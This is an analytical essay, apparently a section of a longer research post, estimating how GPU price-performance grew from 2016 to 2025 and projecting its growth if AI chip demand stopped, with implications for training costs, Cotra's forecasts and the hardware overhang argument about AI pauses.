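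The GTX 1080 and the RTX 5080 make a good worked example because they had similar places in Nvidia's range. Price-performance rose from 14.8 to 56.4 gigaflops per dollar, a factor of 3.8, in 8.7 years:

3.8^(1/8.7) ≈ 1.17, or growth of 17% a year

US consumer prices rose by about a third over the same years, or 3.3% a year, so price-performance grew about 20% a year after inflation. At the baseline rate of 30% a year before inflation, a $999 card in January 2025 would have reached 144 teraflops instead of 56.

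| Comparison | Growth per year | After inflation |
|---|---|---|
| GTX 1080 to RTX 5080 | 17% | 20% |
| GTX 1080 to RTX 2080 Super | 2% | 4% |
| RTX 3080 to RTX 5080 | 7% | 12% |
| RX 480 to RX 9070 XT | 15% | 19% |
| Line fitted to all twelve cards | 17% | 21% |

The 95% confidence interval for the fitted line runs from 10% to 25% in ordinary dollars. Twelve cards are a small sample, but the interval excludes 30%. Fitting the two makers' cards separately gives about 18% for each maker.

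Nvidia's white paper misprints the RTX 3080's FP32 speed as 34.1 teraflops. The correct figure is 29.8 (8,704 cores × 1.71 GHz × 2 operations per cycle). An analyst who used the printed figure would calculate that price-performance grew 3% a year from the RTX 3080 to the RTX 5080, half the true rate.

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a forum post from 2023, used one of these cards to argue that there was no slowdown at all. Its author added the RX 7600 to Ray Kurzweil's chart of computing since 1900 and fitted a curve whose doubling time keeps shrinking and had reached 0.93 years. On that curve, the best cards of March 2025 should have offered around 300 gigaflops per dollar, and the RX 9070 XT offered 81. The author expected new kinds of hardware to keep the curve going, so a slow stretch for gaming cards doesn't refute the idea, but it gives no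 support for using the curve to forecast gaming cards. (The post's table also labels the FP32 speeds of the RTX 4090 and RX 7600 as FP8. The RTX 4090's real FP8 speed, on its tensor cores, is eight times higher.)

### The doubled FP32 units of 2020

Nvidia's gains came mostly in one jump. Peak FP32 per dollar hardly moved between 2016 and 2019, then rose 2.7-fold in 14 months with the RTX 3080, the first gaming card to use the Ampere design. Much of that jump came from letting units that had handled only integer operations also do FP32.

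Games need integer (whole-number) arithmetic as well as FP32, for example to work out where data sits in memory. Each block of a chip in the previous design, Turing, had two paths for calculations, one for FP32 and one for integers. NVIDIA explains in its white paper on Ampere that the new chips can run FP32 on both. This doubled the peak FP32 rate per block, but the second path can do only one kind of work at a time, so a block drops back to its old FP32 rate whenever that path handles integers.

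Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 30-Series Ampere Architecture Deep Dive* cites Nvidia's estimate that about 35% of the calculations in many games are integer ones. That is enough to work out how much FP32 each card can do in a game, if nothing else limits it:

- The RTX 2080 Super does its integers on the separate path, so all 11.1 teraflops are available.
- The RTX 3080 has to fit both kinds into the same slots. FP32 gets 65% of them, and 65% of 29.8 is 19.4 teraflops.

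The gain is then 19.4 ÷ 11.1, or 1.7-fold, instead of the 2.7-fold gain in peak speed. Nvidia claims "up to 1.7x" for ordinary game graphics. Hexus' *GA102 as GeForce RTX 3080* similarly describes the extra FP32 as fantastic for general computing but "less relevant in gaming".

Halving the speed of every Nvidia card from 2020 on would be the wrong way to correct for this. The GTX 1080's cores also had to take turns between integer and floating-point arithmetic, because Nvidia only introduced the separate integer path later, with Turing. The RTX 5080's cores take turns too, and have the same peak rate for both. Halving the newer card's speed alone would cut growth from the GTX 1080 to the RTX 5080 from 17% to 8% a year.

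| Card | Peak gigaflops per dollar | FP32 left over when 35% of the work is integer |
|---|---|---|
| GTX 1080 | 14.8 | 9.6 |
| RTX 2080 Super | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| RTX 3080 | 42.6 | 27.7 |
| RTX 5080 | 56.4 | 36.6 |

Both columns show growth of 17% a year from the first card to the last. The Turing card is the exception, so the counting problem affects any comparison that starts or ends with it. By the second measure, Nvidia's progress was also steadier, at 17% a year between 2016 and 2019 instead of 2%.

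From late 2022, AMD's gaming chips could start two FP32 operations at once on each unit, and AMD doubled its peak figures accordingly. The pairing works only when the compiler finds two suitable operations, a limit similar to the one on AMD's groups of five before 2012. Counting each pair once halves the figures for the RX 7600 and RX 9070 XT. Growth from the RX 480 to the RX 9070 XT then drops from 15% to 6% a year, and the rate fitted to all twelve cards drops from 17% to 13%. For most programs, the true growth rates are somewhere in between.

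Performance in real games also depends on memory. The RTX 5080 has three times the GTX 1080's memory bandwidth, but bandwidth per dollar grew only 7% a year between the two cards, compared with 15% in the baseline decade. Nvidia partly compensated by increasing the largest cache from 5 megabytes on the RTX 3080 to 64 on the RTX 5080. Even so, The FPS Review's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5080 GPU Family Specifications* found that the card "underwhelms in performance" and was only slightly faster than the previous generation at the same price.

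### Where the growth went

The earlier split between transistors and design can be repeated for the later pair of cards. The GTX 1080 has 7.2 billion transistors and the RTX 5080 has 45.6 billion.

| Growth per year | 8800 GTX to GTX 1080 | GTX 1080 to RTX 5080 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per dollar | 28% | 17% |
| Peak FLOP/s per transistor | 10% | 0% |
| Peak FLOP/s per dollar | 40% | 17% |

About half of the slowdown happened because transistors got cheaper more slowly, and the other half because peak speed per transistor stopped rising. The later card ran at 1.5 times the clock speed but had a third fewer cores per transistor, which cancelled the gain.

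Nvidia used the other transistors for things that FP32 figures don't measure. The big cache uses about 3 billion (64 megabytes at six transistors per bit), or 7% of the chip. Tensor cores and the units for ray tracing, a way of drawing realistic light, use others. Gamers are therefore paying for some AI hardware, much as they paid for FP64 circuits in 2010.

If the RTX 5080 had as many cores per transistor as the GTX 1080 and kept its own clock speed, it would reach 85 teraflops, and growth would have been 22% a year, still well short of 30%. This is a generous upper limit on the effect of using transistors for AI, because it also counts the cache and ray-tracing units as AI hardware, and because the extra cores would probably have needed a slower clock to stay within the power limit.

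### Memory and supply in 2026

AI companies and gamers compete for the same factories. TSMC makes chips for both, and the few companies that make memory for AI systems also make it for gaming cards. When chips and memory are both scarce, Nvidia earns more by using them in data-centre products. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Data Center Revenue Reached $193.7 Billion in Fiscal 2026* (2026) puts gaming revenue at $16.0 billion in the fiscal year to January 2026, which is 7% of Nvidia's revenue.

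During 2026 this competition reached the shops:

- In July, Saleem (2026), in *NVIDIA Hikes Graphics Card Prices For The Third Time This Year*, reported increases of up to 30%, affecting many more models than a rise in May.
- In August, the card maker PC Partner warned of tight supply for the rest of the year. James (2026), in *The rest of this year is going to suck even harder*, adds that memory wasn't the only cause.
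- In October, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly halts GeForce RTX 5090 production* relayed a leaked notice that Nvidia had stopped making the RTX 5090. A second leaker said its chip would go only into data-centre and professional cards.
- In November, Allan (2026), in *Nvidia might be about to cut GPU supply in a major way*, covered a rumour that Nvidia would supply 20% to 30% fewer gaming GPUs over the following months.

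Nvidia hasn't confirmed the last two reports. The November rumour started on a Chinese distributors' forum, and *Nvidia Reportedly Cuts Gaming GPU Supply by Up to 30%* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the cut may apply only to China. The prices it gives are harder to dismiss. The card maker Colorful raised its wholesale price for the RTX 5080 by about $420 in November, and one American listing for the RTX 5090 was above $6,200, more than three times the official price. Manufacturers were reportedly steering distributors towards the RTX 3050 and 3060, which came out several years earlier.

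New models seem to have been affected too. Nvidia never launched a planned "Super" version of the RTX 50 series with 24 GB of memory, according to Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Claude*. Anthropic's Claude wrote that summary, so the claim still needs checking. It is consistent with the October leak, which described a 24 GB version of the RTX 5080 as still to come.

The price rises were large enough to undo years of progress. Adding Colorful's $420 to the RTX 5080's launch price would bring the card to $1,419, or 39.7 gigaflops per dollar, and reduce growth since the GTX 1080 from 17% a year to 10%. At $6,200, the RTX 5090 offers 16.9 gigaflops per dollar, barely more than the GTX 1080 did in 2016, although a single listing is weak evidence of what most people paid.

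The long-run trend is better measured up to the launch prices of early 2025, for the same reason that a series shouldn't end during a cryptocurrency boom. The shortage is still useful evidence, because it shows that AI orders raised the price of gaming cards whose chips hadn't changed. But it came too late to explain the slow growth up to January 2025.

Nvidia's accounts don't show how many gaming cards AI orders displaced. Figures in Blackwood (2026), *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, imply that sales outside data centres rose roughly 40% from a year earlier, to about $8.2 billion in the latest quarter. Higher prices could explain that rise even if Nvidia shipped fewer cards. The total also includes workstations and cars, and Nvidia stopped reporting gaming separately in April 2026, according to Our World in Data's *NVIDIA’s quarterly revenue by market segment*.

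### What gamers gained from AI money

AI orders have also helped gaming cards, mainly by paying for research. Nvidia reported operating expenses, which include research, of $9.2 billion for the quarter to October 2026, more than all its revenue from outside data centres. If those other businesses had to fund research on their own, the budget would have to be far smaller.

Some of the research serves both gaming and data-centre products. Nvidia announced its Blackwell design for data centres in March 2024 and used it for the RTX 50 gaming cards ten months later. In the previous generation, gaming and data-centre chips had separate designs, according to the encyclopedia article *GeForce RTX 50 series*. Sharing a design spreads its cost over many more chips but also gives AI customers more influence over what it includes.

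Gamers also got AI features. Nvidia's DLSS software draws a game at a low resolution and uses a neural network, running on the tensor cores, to fill in the missing detail. Newer versions also generate extra frames. When it launched the RTX 50 cards, NVIDIA (2025) advertised a "2x performance increase" and credited it to AI, DLSS 4 and small neural networks built into the drawing process. From the RTX 4090 to the RTX 5090, peak speed in ordinary FP32 arithmetic rose only 27% and the price rose 25%, so FP32 per dollar grew by under 2% in more than two years.

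The RTX 5080's tensor cores reach 225 teraflops in FP16 without sparsity, which is 3,600 trillion bit-operations per second, or 3,600 billion per dollar. The GTX 1080 offered 474 billion per dollar. Measured this way, price-performance for someone who can use the tensor cores grew 26% a year between the two cards, compared with 17% for ordinary FP32.

Whether AI helped or hurt gaming cards therefore depends on the measure. FP32 per dollar leaves out most of the benefits gamers got from AI research and includes the cost of the hardware for them. It is still the right measure for a control group, because a world without deep learning would have had neither the benefits nor the hardware. But gaming cards probably score a little lower on it than they would have in that world.

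### Manufacturing, competition or AI

The slowdown has three plausible explanations. Manufacturing may have become more expensive, Nvidia may have faced too little competition to force it to pass on its savings, or AI may have taken chips and engineers that would otherwise have gone to gaming. For the years up to 2025, the evidence best supports higher manufacturing costs, followed closely by weak competition.

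The move to TSMC's 4N process in 2022 shows why the first two are hard to separate. The RTX 5080 has 2.7 times as many transistors per square millimetre as the RTX 3080, which Samsung made on an older process. But buyers paid $2.64 per square millimetre for the newer card and $1.11 for the older one, so transistors per dollar rose only 13% in more than four years. TSMC surely charged more than Samsung for a finer process, and the RTX 3080 used chips with a fifth of their cores switched off, which are cheaper to produce. Nvidia may also have raised its margin on gaming cards, but it doesn't publish that margin, and the company-wide figure now mostly reflects data centres.

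AMD provides the best check on whether AI slowed the progress of Nvidia's gaming cards. It had far less AI business than Nvidia for most of this period, so its engineers had less to distract them from gaming. If AI work had been the main constraint on Nvidia's cards, AMD's should have improved faster. Their price-performance grew at about the same rate as Nvidia's by AMD's own count of operations, and more slowly if each pair of operations is counted as one. This suggests a shared cause, such as TSMC's prices. AMD may also have been content to follow Nvidia's prices, which would look the same in these figures.

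Price-performance growth also slowed before AI dominated Nvidia's sales. It was already down to between 2% and 17% a year from 2016 to 2019, depending on how integers are treated, and data centres brought in only a fifth of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2018. AI customers did not take a better manufacturing process away from gamers later either, because Nvidia's main AI chips of 2025 used a process closely related to the RTX 5080's.

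Nvidia's gaming revenue rose almost fourfold between fiscal 2017 and fiscal 2026 while improvement in price-performance slowed, so a lack of gaming money is a poor explanation for the slowdown.

Without the AI boom, the price-performance of gaming cards would probably have improved by 13% to 22% a year from 2016 to early 2025. The lower figure comes from the twelve-card fit with each AMD pair counted once, and the upper figure assumes that all the extra transistors would have gone to ordinary cores instead. The true rate could be below 13% if Nvidia's AI income paid for gains that sales to gamers couldn't have funded. Either way, 30% a year fits 2006 to 2016 much better than the years since.

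A fall in AI orders would test the explanations better than any of these comparisons. If AI demand is keeping gaming cards expensive, their prices should drop within months, as memory and factory space free up. If the cause is the cost of making smaller transistors, prices should fall back to about their 2025 launch levels and then improve slowly.

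## Projecting price-performance in a world without AI orders

A projection needs a growth rate for price-performance and an estimate of how far prices would move right after AI orders stopped. The 2006 to 2016 rate of about 30% a year is probably too high now, because gaming cards have improved much more slowly since 2016 and progress in chip manufacturing has slowed further. But prices could fall a lot at first, because Nvidia sells its AI chips for several times what they cost to make.

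### What a transistor costs now

Cheaper transistors accounted for 60% to 80% of price-performance growth in the baseline period, but analysts disagree about whether transistors are still getting cheaper. Or-Bach, who runs a company that develops 3D chips, cites a 2023 talk in which Google's Milind Shah said the cost per transistor had been flat since the 28 nm node. Constantin's *The Transistor Cliff* cites a consultancy's figures in which the cost stopped falling in 2011 and later rose.

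The GTX 980, a 28 nm gaming card from 2014, had 9.5 million transistors per dollar of its price, and the RTX 5080, a gaming card from 2025, had 45.6 million. That growth of 16% a year would be hard to explain if Nvidia's cost per transistor had not fallen.

Wafer prices offer a rough check. A wafer is the disc of silicon, 300 mm across, on which a factory makes many chips at once. Epoch AI puts the price of a wafer for Nvidia's B200, an AI chip on a process close to the RTX 5080's, at $17,000. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's wafer pricing now $18,000 for a 3nm wafer*, wafer prices more than tripled in ten years, so the older wafers cost less than $6,000. Ignoring defects, the silicon costs:

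- $0.24 per mm² for the RTX 5080, which has 121 million transistors in each mm². That is $2.00 per billion transistors.
- At most $0.085 per mm² for the GTX 980, which has 13 million transistors in each mm². That is at most $6.50 per billion.

Even if a 28 nm wafer cost only $3,000, the cost per transistor fell by almost 40% between these cards.

The gains since then have been much smaller. SemiAnalysis calculated that TSMC's 3 nm process fits about 56% more transistors on a wafer that costs about 35% more, so a dollar buys roughly 15% more transistors. SemiAnalysis called this the weakest improvement from a major new process in over 50 years. Reports disagree on the price of 2 nm wafers. In *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, Sims cites a report that a wafer costs 66% more than at 3 nm. PhoneArena cites another that puts the increase at 10% to 20%, because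 3 nm wafers had already become more expensive. If 2 nm fits 15% more transistors on a wafer, the cost per transistor rises by about 45% if wafers cost 66% more, and hardly changes if they cost 10% to 20% more.

The most pessimistic recent estimate is for very large AI chips, which are more likely to contain a defect than smaller ones. In *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, Bajarin (2026) models the cost of a billion transistors as rising from about $5.40 at TSMC's 5 nm node to about $11 at A16, an upcoming node for AI chips. He is more confident that the cost is rising than he is in the exact figures.

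The reported prices conflict, but the cost per transistor probably fell a lot between 28 nm and 5 nm and has barely changed since.

 It may now be rising for very large chips on the newest nodes.

The cost of transistors has little effect on today's AI chip prices. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts the processor silicon at under 15% of the production cost, or less than $960. At the gross margin of about 80% that Epoch AI estimates, the chip sells for around $32,000, so the silicon is about 3% of the price. Doubling the cost of transistors would add less than $1,000 to the production cost. If margins fell, the cost of transistors would matter much more.

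### Slower nodes and shorter numbers

Transistor density rose 34% a year from the 8800 GTX to the GTX 1080. TSMC's plans imply far slower growth. TSMC (2025) expected its 2 nm process to enter volume production late that year and its successor, A14, to follow in 2028. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) lists A14 as 1.23 times as dense for logic, the part of a chip that calculates. TSMC (2026) then plans a 6% shrink, called A13, for 2029. Together these make

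1.23 × 1.06 ≈ 1.30 in four years, or about 7% a year

A14 should also use up to 30% less power at the same speed, which helps because power limits how fast large chips can run. Wong, Koch and Chiang write that improvements in size, power and cost have "slowed to a crawl", though they add that the industry has often proved pessimists wrong (*Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, 2026).

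Physical limits may slow progress further. Epoch AI modelled what happens to GPUs once transistors can't shrink any more and designers can't use fewer of them per core. In the model, progress stops between 2027 and 2035, with GPUs at 100 to 1,000 teraflops in FP32. The RTX 5090 already reaches 105 teraflops. The model leaves out chips with several layers of transistors, which Constantin considers one of the main ways past the limit. But each extra layer costs money to make, so stacking would probably improve performance per chip more than performance per dollar.

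Shorter number formats can't provide much more growth either. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, says that common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room to shrink further. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that raw operations per second had grown about 20% a year, with tensor cores and shorter formats adding to that. An analyst who extends the total growth of the AI era assumes that engineers will find something else that yields gains as large as those from tensor cores and shorter formats.

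### How far prices could fall at once

After a halt, GPU price-performance wouldn't drop back to its 2016 level, because Nvidia and its rivals would still know how to build tensor cores. Sellers would also have to accept lower margins, because AI companies would no longer be competing for scarce chips.

If Nvidia's gross margin fell from 74.8% to its fiscal 2017 level of 58.8%, performance per dollar would rise 1.6-fold. A fall to the fiscal 2007 level of 42.4% would raise it 2.3-fold. The same calculation for the B200, starting from an 80% margin, gives 2.1-fold and 2.9-fold increases. Those two figures are probably too high, because Nvidia sells most of these chips inside larger systems, where Epoch AI expects margins to be lower.

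Chips that companies design for themselves give similar figures, since Epoch AI prices them without most of the designer's margin. Amazon's Trainium2 offers 1.9 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, and Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times as much.

Cheaper memory could lower GPU prices further. Memory makes up $2,900 of the B200's production cost, and its makers have also been selling during a shortage. If memory prices halved, the chip would cost 23% less to make.

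Most of these estimates fall between 1.5 and 3 times. The gain can happen only once, so it should be kept out of the growth rate. At 10% growth a year, a doubling takes more than seven years, so over a short pause the fall in margins could matter more than all the technical progress, though it matters much less over several decades. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forum post about AI training, estimates that removing all avoidable margins would shorten a 22-year projection by 2.8 years.

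### Three cases

The ranges below are judgements, not confidence intervals. Each growth rate combines a guess about transistors per dollar with a guess about chip design. The rates are in nominal dollars and apply after any one-off gain.

| | All AI demand disappears | Only frontier training halts | Deep learning never took off |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off gain | 1.5 to 3 times | 1 to 1.5 times | None |
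| Transistors per dollar, growth per year | 0% to 10% | 5% to 17% | 0% to 10% |
| Design, growth per year | 2% to 5% | 5% to 10% | 5% to 10% |
| Price-performance, growth per year | 2% to 16% | 10% to 29% | 5% to 21% |

If all AI demand disappeared, price-performance would improve quickly as prices fell, then slowly. According to Epoch AI, the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, and owners with no use for them would sell. Used chips could then sell for less than new ones cost to make, which would leave chipmakers with few orders for years.

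Chip manufacturers would also have less reason to invest. Bajarin estimates that the equipment to process 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at 5 nm and costs $28 billion to $30 billion at the newest nodes. He thinks that without AI, rising costs would have put "a much harder ceiling" on progress. Phone makers would still buy chips made on some new nodes, though. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC is developing A14 and A13 for phones and other consumer devices, and A16 and A12 separately for AI and other heavy computing. Without AI orders, A16 and A12 would lose most of their customers, but A14 and A13 might survive.

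Without AI orders, Nvidia would still have substantial revenue, since it now sells more outside data centres in a quarter than the whole company sold in fiscal 2017. But those sales don't cover its current operating expenses, so it would have to cut research heavily. The range for design is therefore based on gains about half as large as in the baseline.

**Only frontier training halts.** If companies stopped training the most capable ("frontier") models, they would still buy chips to run existing ones. Fortune (2026) reports that chip production can't keep up with demand and that AI systems that carry out tasks on their own use far more computing per task. Some chips would move from training to running models, which might ease the shortage without ending it, so margins would fall less than if all AI orders stopped.

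Chipmakers would keep their largest customers and could keep paying for new nodes and designs. The top of the range assumes that transistors per dollar grow 17% a year, the AI-era rate after excluding the rise in Nvidia's margins. The bottom assumes that demand for running models levels off because no better ones arrive. It's hard to know how likely that is because the same chips can train and run models, and sales figures don't separate the two uses.

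**If deep learning had never taken off**, gaming cards would have improved by perhaps 13% to 22% a year from 2016 to early 2025. The lower range in the table allows for slower improvement in process nodes since 2016. Chip design would continue at its old pace because chipmakers would never have lost a big customer. But the starting level for neural networks would be lower, at 43 to 84 gigaflops per dollar in FP32, compared with 225 in FP16 for the RTX 5080's tensor cores.

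These estimates use the middle of each range. If all AI demand disappeared, a twofold gain from lower prices followed by 9% growth a year would let a dollar buy 3.1 times as much performance after five years and 4.7 times as much after ten. If only frontier training halted, a 1.2-fold gain followed by 19% growth a year would let it buy 2.9 times as much after five years and 6.8 times as much after ten. The two cases are close after five years, even though one growth rate is about twice the other.

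### What a billion-dollar training run would cost later

Suppose a training run needs $1 billion of computing today. The table shows what the same computing would cost later at various rates of price-performance growth, assuming no one-off fall in prices.

| Growth per year | A dollar buys, after 5 years | Cost of the run | A dollar buys, after 10 years | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times as much | $621 million | 2.6 times as much | $386 million |
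| 15% | 2 times | $497 million | 4 times | $247 million |
| 26% | 3 times | $315 million | 10 times | $99 million |
| 33% | 4 times | $240 million | 17 times | $58 million |
| 49% | 7 times | $136 million | 54 times | $19 million |

An annual rate of 15% is near the top of the range if all AI demand disappears, and 26% is near the top if only frontier training halts. The 33% rate is close to the old baseline adjusted for inflation, and 49% is the recent rate for AI chips. Growth of 10% is within the range in all three cases.

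The table assumes that the whole cost falls with the price of chips. *Slowdown After 2028* puts the full cost of a large system at about $45,000 per H100, roughly two-thirds of which is the chip. If buildings, networking and power didn't get cheaper, the run would still cost about $400 million after ten years of 26% growth, not $99 million. That estimate is too pessimistic, because a more powerful chip also needs less space and electricity for the same work. Epoch AI finds that leading chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, but that rate would probably slow along with everything else.

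Better algorithms would also lower the cost, and it's important to count their effect separately. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain that hardware price-performance determines how many operations a budget buys, and algorithmic efficiency determines how good a model those operations produce.

Their example is a program that labels photographs with 93% accuracy. Training it cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of at least 200-fold. They cite estimates that the computing needed for this task halved every nine months while price-performance doubled about every two years. Over four years, that gives

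40 (algorithms) × 4 (hardware) = 160

This roughly matches the fall in cost, most of which came from better algorithms. Attributing the whole 200-fold gain to hardware would greatly overestimate how fast chips improve.

The same mistake is easy to make with the price of using AI models. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) find in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. On a log scale, a 49% annual improvement in hardware price-performance would explain only about a quarter of a fivefold fall.

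Better algorithms would further reduce the cost of the run in the $1 billion example. If the operations needed for a given result halved every two years, the run would need 5.7 times fewer operations after five years. With hardware price-performance growing 26% a year, its cost would fall to $56 million instead of $315 million. A halt might also slow algorithmic progress, since researchers use large amounts of computing to test ideas. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guesses, with low confidence, that the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve after a pause in hiring and computing growth.

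### Cotra's assumption

Forecasts of AI progress are sensitive to the growth rate of price-performance. In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra estimated when someone would be able to afford to train a transformative AI system. She used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing the training might need, and made assumptions about how much developers would spend and how much computing a dollar would buy.

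Epoch AI quotes Cotra's assumption that price-performance would double roughly every 2.5 years around 2025, or grow 32% a year. Cotra thought this was faster than progress from about 2008 to 2018, when the doubling time was three to four years, or 19% to 26% a year. That range is close to the baseline's best-value trend, excluding the jump in value before mid-2008.

Cotra's unit is the total number of operations a dollar buys, not operations per second. To convert, multiply by how long the chip runs. A card with 50 gigaflops per dollar that runs at its peak for three years does

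50 billion × 95 million seconds ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar

As long as chips last equally long and programs use the same share of their peak speed, both measures grow at the same rate.

Suppose a system needs 1,000 times as much computing as today's largest budget can buy, and the budget never grows. That takes ten doublings:

- 25 years at Cotra's rate
- 30 to 40 years at the rate Cotra gave for 2008 to 2018
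- about 72 years at 10% a year

So far, Cotra's assumption looks somewhat low for AI chips and much too high for gaming cards, which improved 17% a year. It may suit a forecast in which AI orders continue but would be a poor choice for one in which they stop.

*Slowdown After 2028* projects that the computing power of the largest training systems will grow about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, mostly because companies spend more. It then describes a scenario in which spending stops growing and only price-performance improves, by a factor of 1.4 a year. Another 2,000-fold increase would then take about 22 years. But AI spending helps fund that improvement. If price-performance improved by only 15% a year, the same increase would take 54 years, and physical limits would probably stop it first.

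### The hardware overhang argument

People who worry about hardware overhang expect cheaper chips to cause a jump in capabilities when a pause ends. A jump would leave developers less time to find problems at each level of capability than gradual progress would.

The projections show how big the jump from cheaper chips might be. According to Epoch AI, the computing used to train leading language models has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020. Each doubling of price-performance during a pause therefore stores up about five months of normal growth. After a five-year pause, the stored growth would be:

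| Price-performance growth during the pause | Stored growth after five years |
|---|---|
| 15% a year | 5 months |
| 26% a year | 9 months |
| 33% a year | 11 months |
| 49% a year | 15 months |

A one-off doubling of price-performance from lower margins would add another five months, but developers would still recover only a small part of the five years they had lost. This comparison makes pauses look slightly more effective than they would be, because training runs can't keep growing so fast. Their cost has been rising 3.5-fold a year, and at that rate a run that costs $1 billion today would cost $525 billion in five years.

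The best reply is that the table holds budgets fixed. Spending accounts for almost 80% of the growth in training compute on a log scale, and developers might not return with their old budgets. If a pause covered only frontier training, they could keep building data centres to run existing models, then switch them to training when it ended. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. Two years at that pace would raise quarterly sales about sixfold, while two years of 26% annual growth would raise price-performance only 1.6-fold. A larger stock of chips is therefore the main danger in this kind of pause, and a much greater one than cheaper chips.

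A halt to all AI demand should let much less unused computing power build up. AI Impacts objects that chips wouldn't keep improving as usual without one of their main markets, and that objection is strongest here. There would also be fewer new chips to buy. Fortune notes that a factory may cost tens of billions of dollars and take several years to build, and that manufacturers are wary of expanding in case demand crashes. They would surely be warier after a crash. Developers could use old chips, but those become outdated quickly. In normal times, the last frontier model trained on a leading chip appears a median of 3.9 years after the chip's release, according to Epoch AI.

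Even if hardware is plentiful, developers might not be able to use it immediately. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, and a commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* points out that much larger training runs also take time to get working. These delays spread out the jump, but least where companies already have large data centres for running models.

Governments could also end a pause gradually by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps. That would prevent the jump if everyone obeyed, but cheaper chips make the limits harder to enforce. As costs fall, more organisations can afford a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the "access effect". A run that costs $1 billion today would cost $386 million after ten years if price-performance grew 10% a year, and $99 million if it grew 26% a year. Many more companies and governments could afford the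 lower price, and inspectors would have to watch all of them. Slow hardware progress therefore makes a long pause easier to maintain, and also makes the jump at the end smaller.

People still disagree about whether AI's level at a given date matters more than how fast it changes. Cheaper chips alone would still leave developers behind where they would have been without the pause, so someone who mainly wants more time before very capable systems arrive has little reason to worry about cheaper chips. Someone who thinks safety research only works on the most capable models of the day may prefer steady progress to a pause followed by a sudden jump. For that person, the case against a pause is strongest when the pause stops training but lets data centres keep growing.
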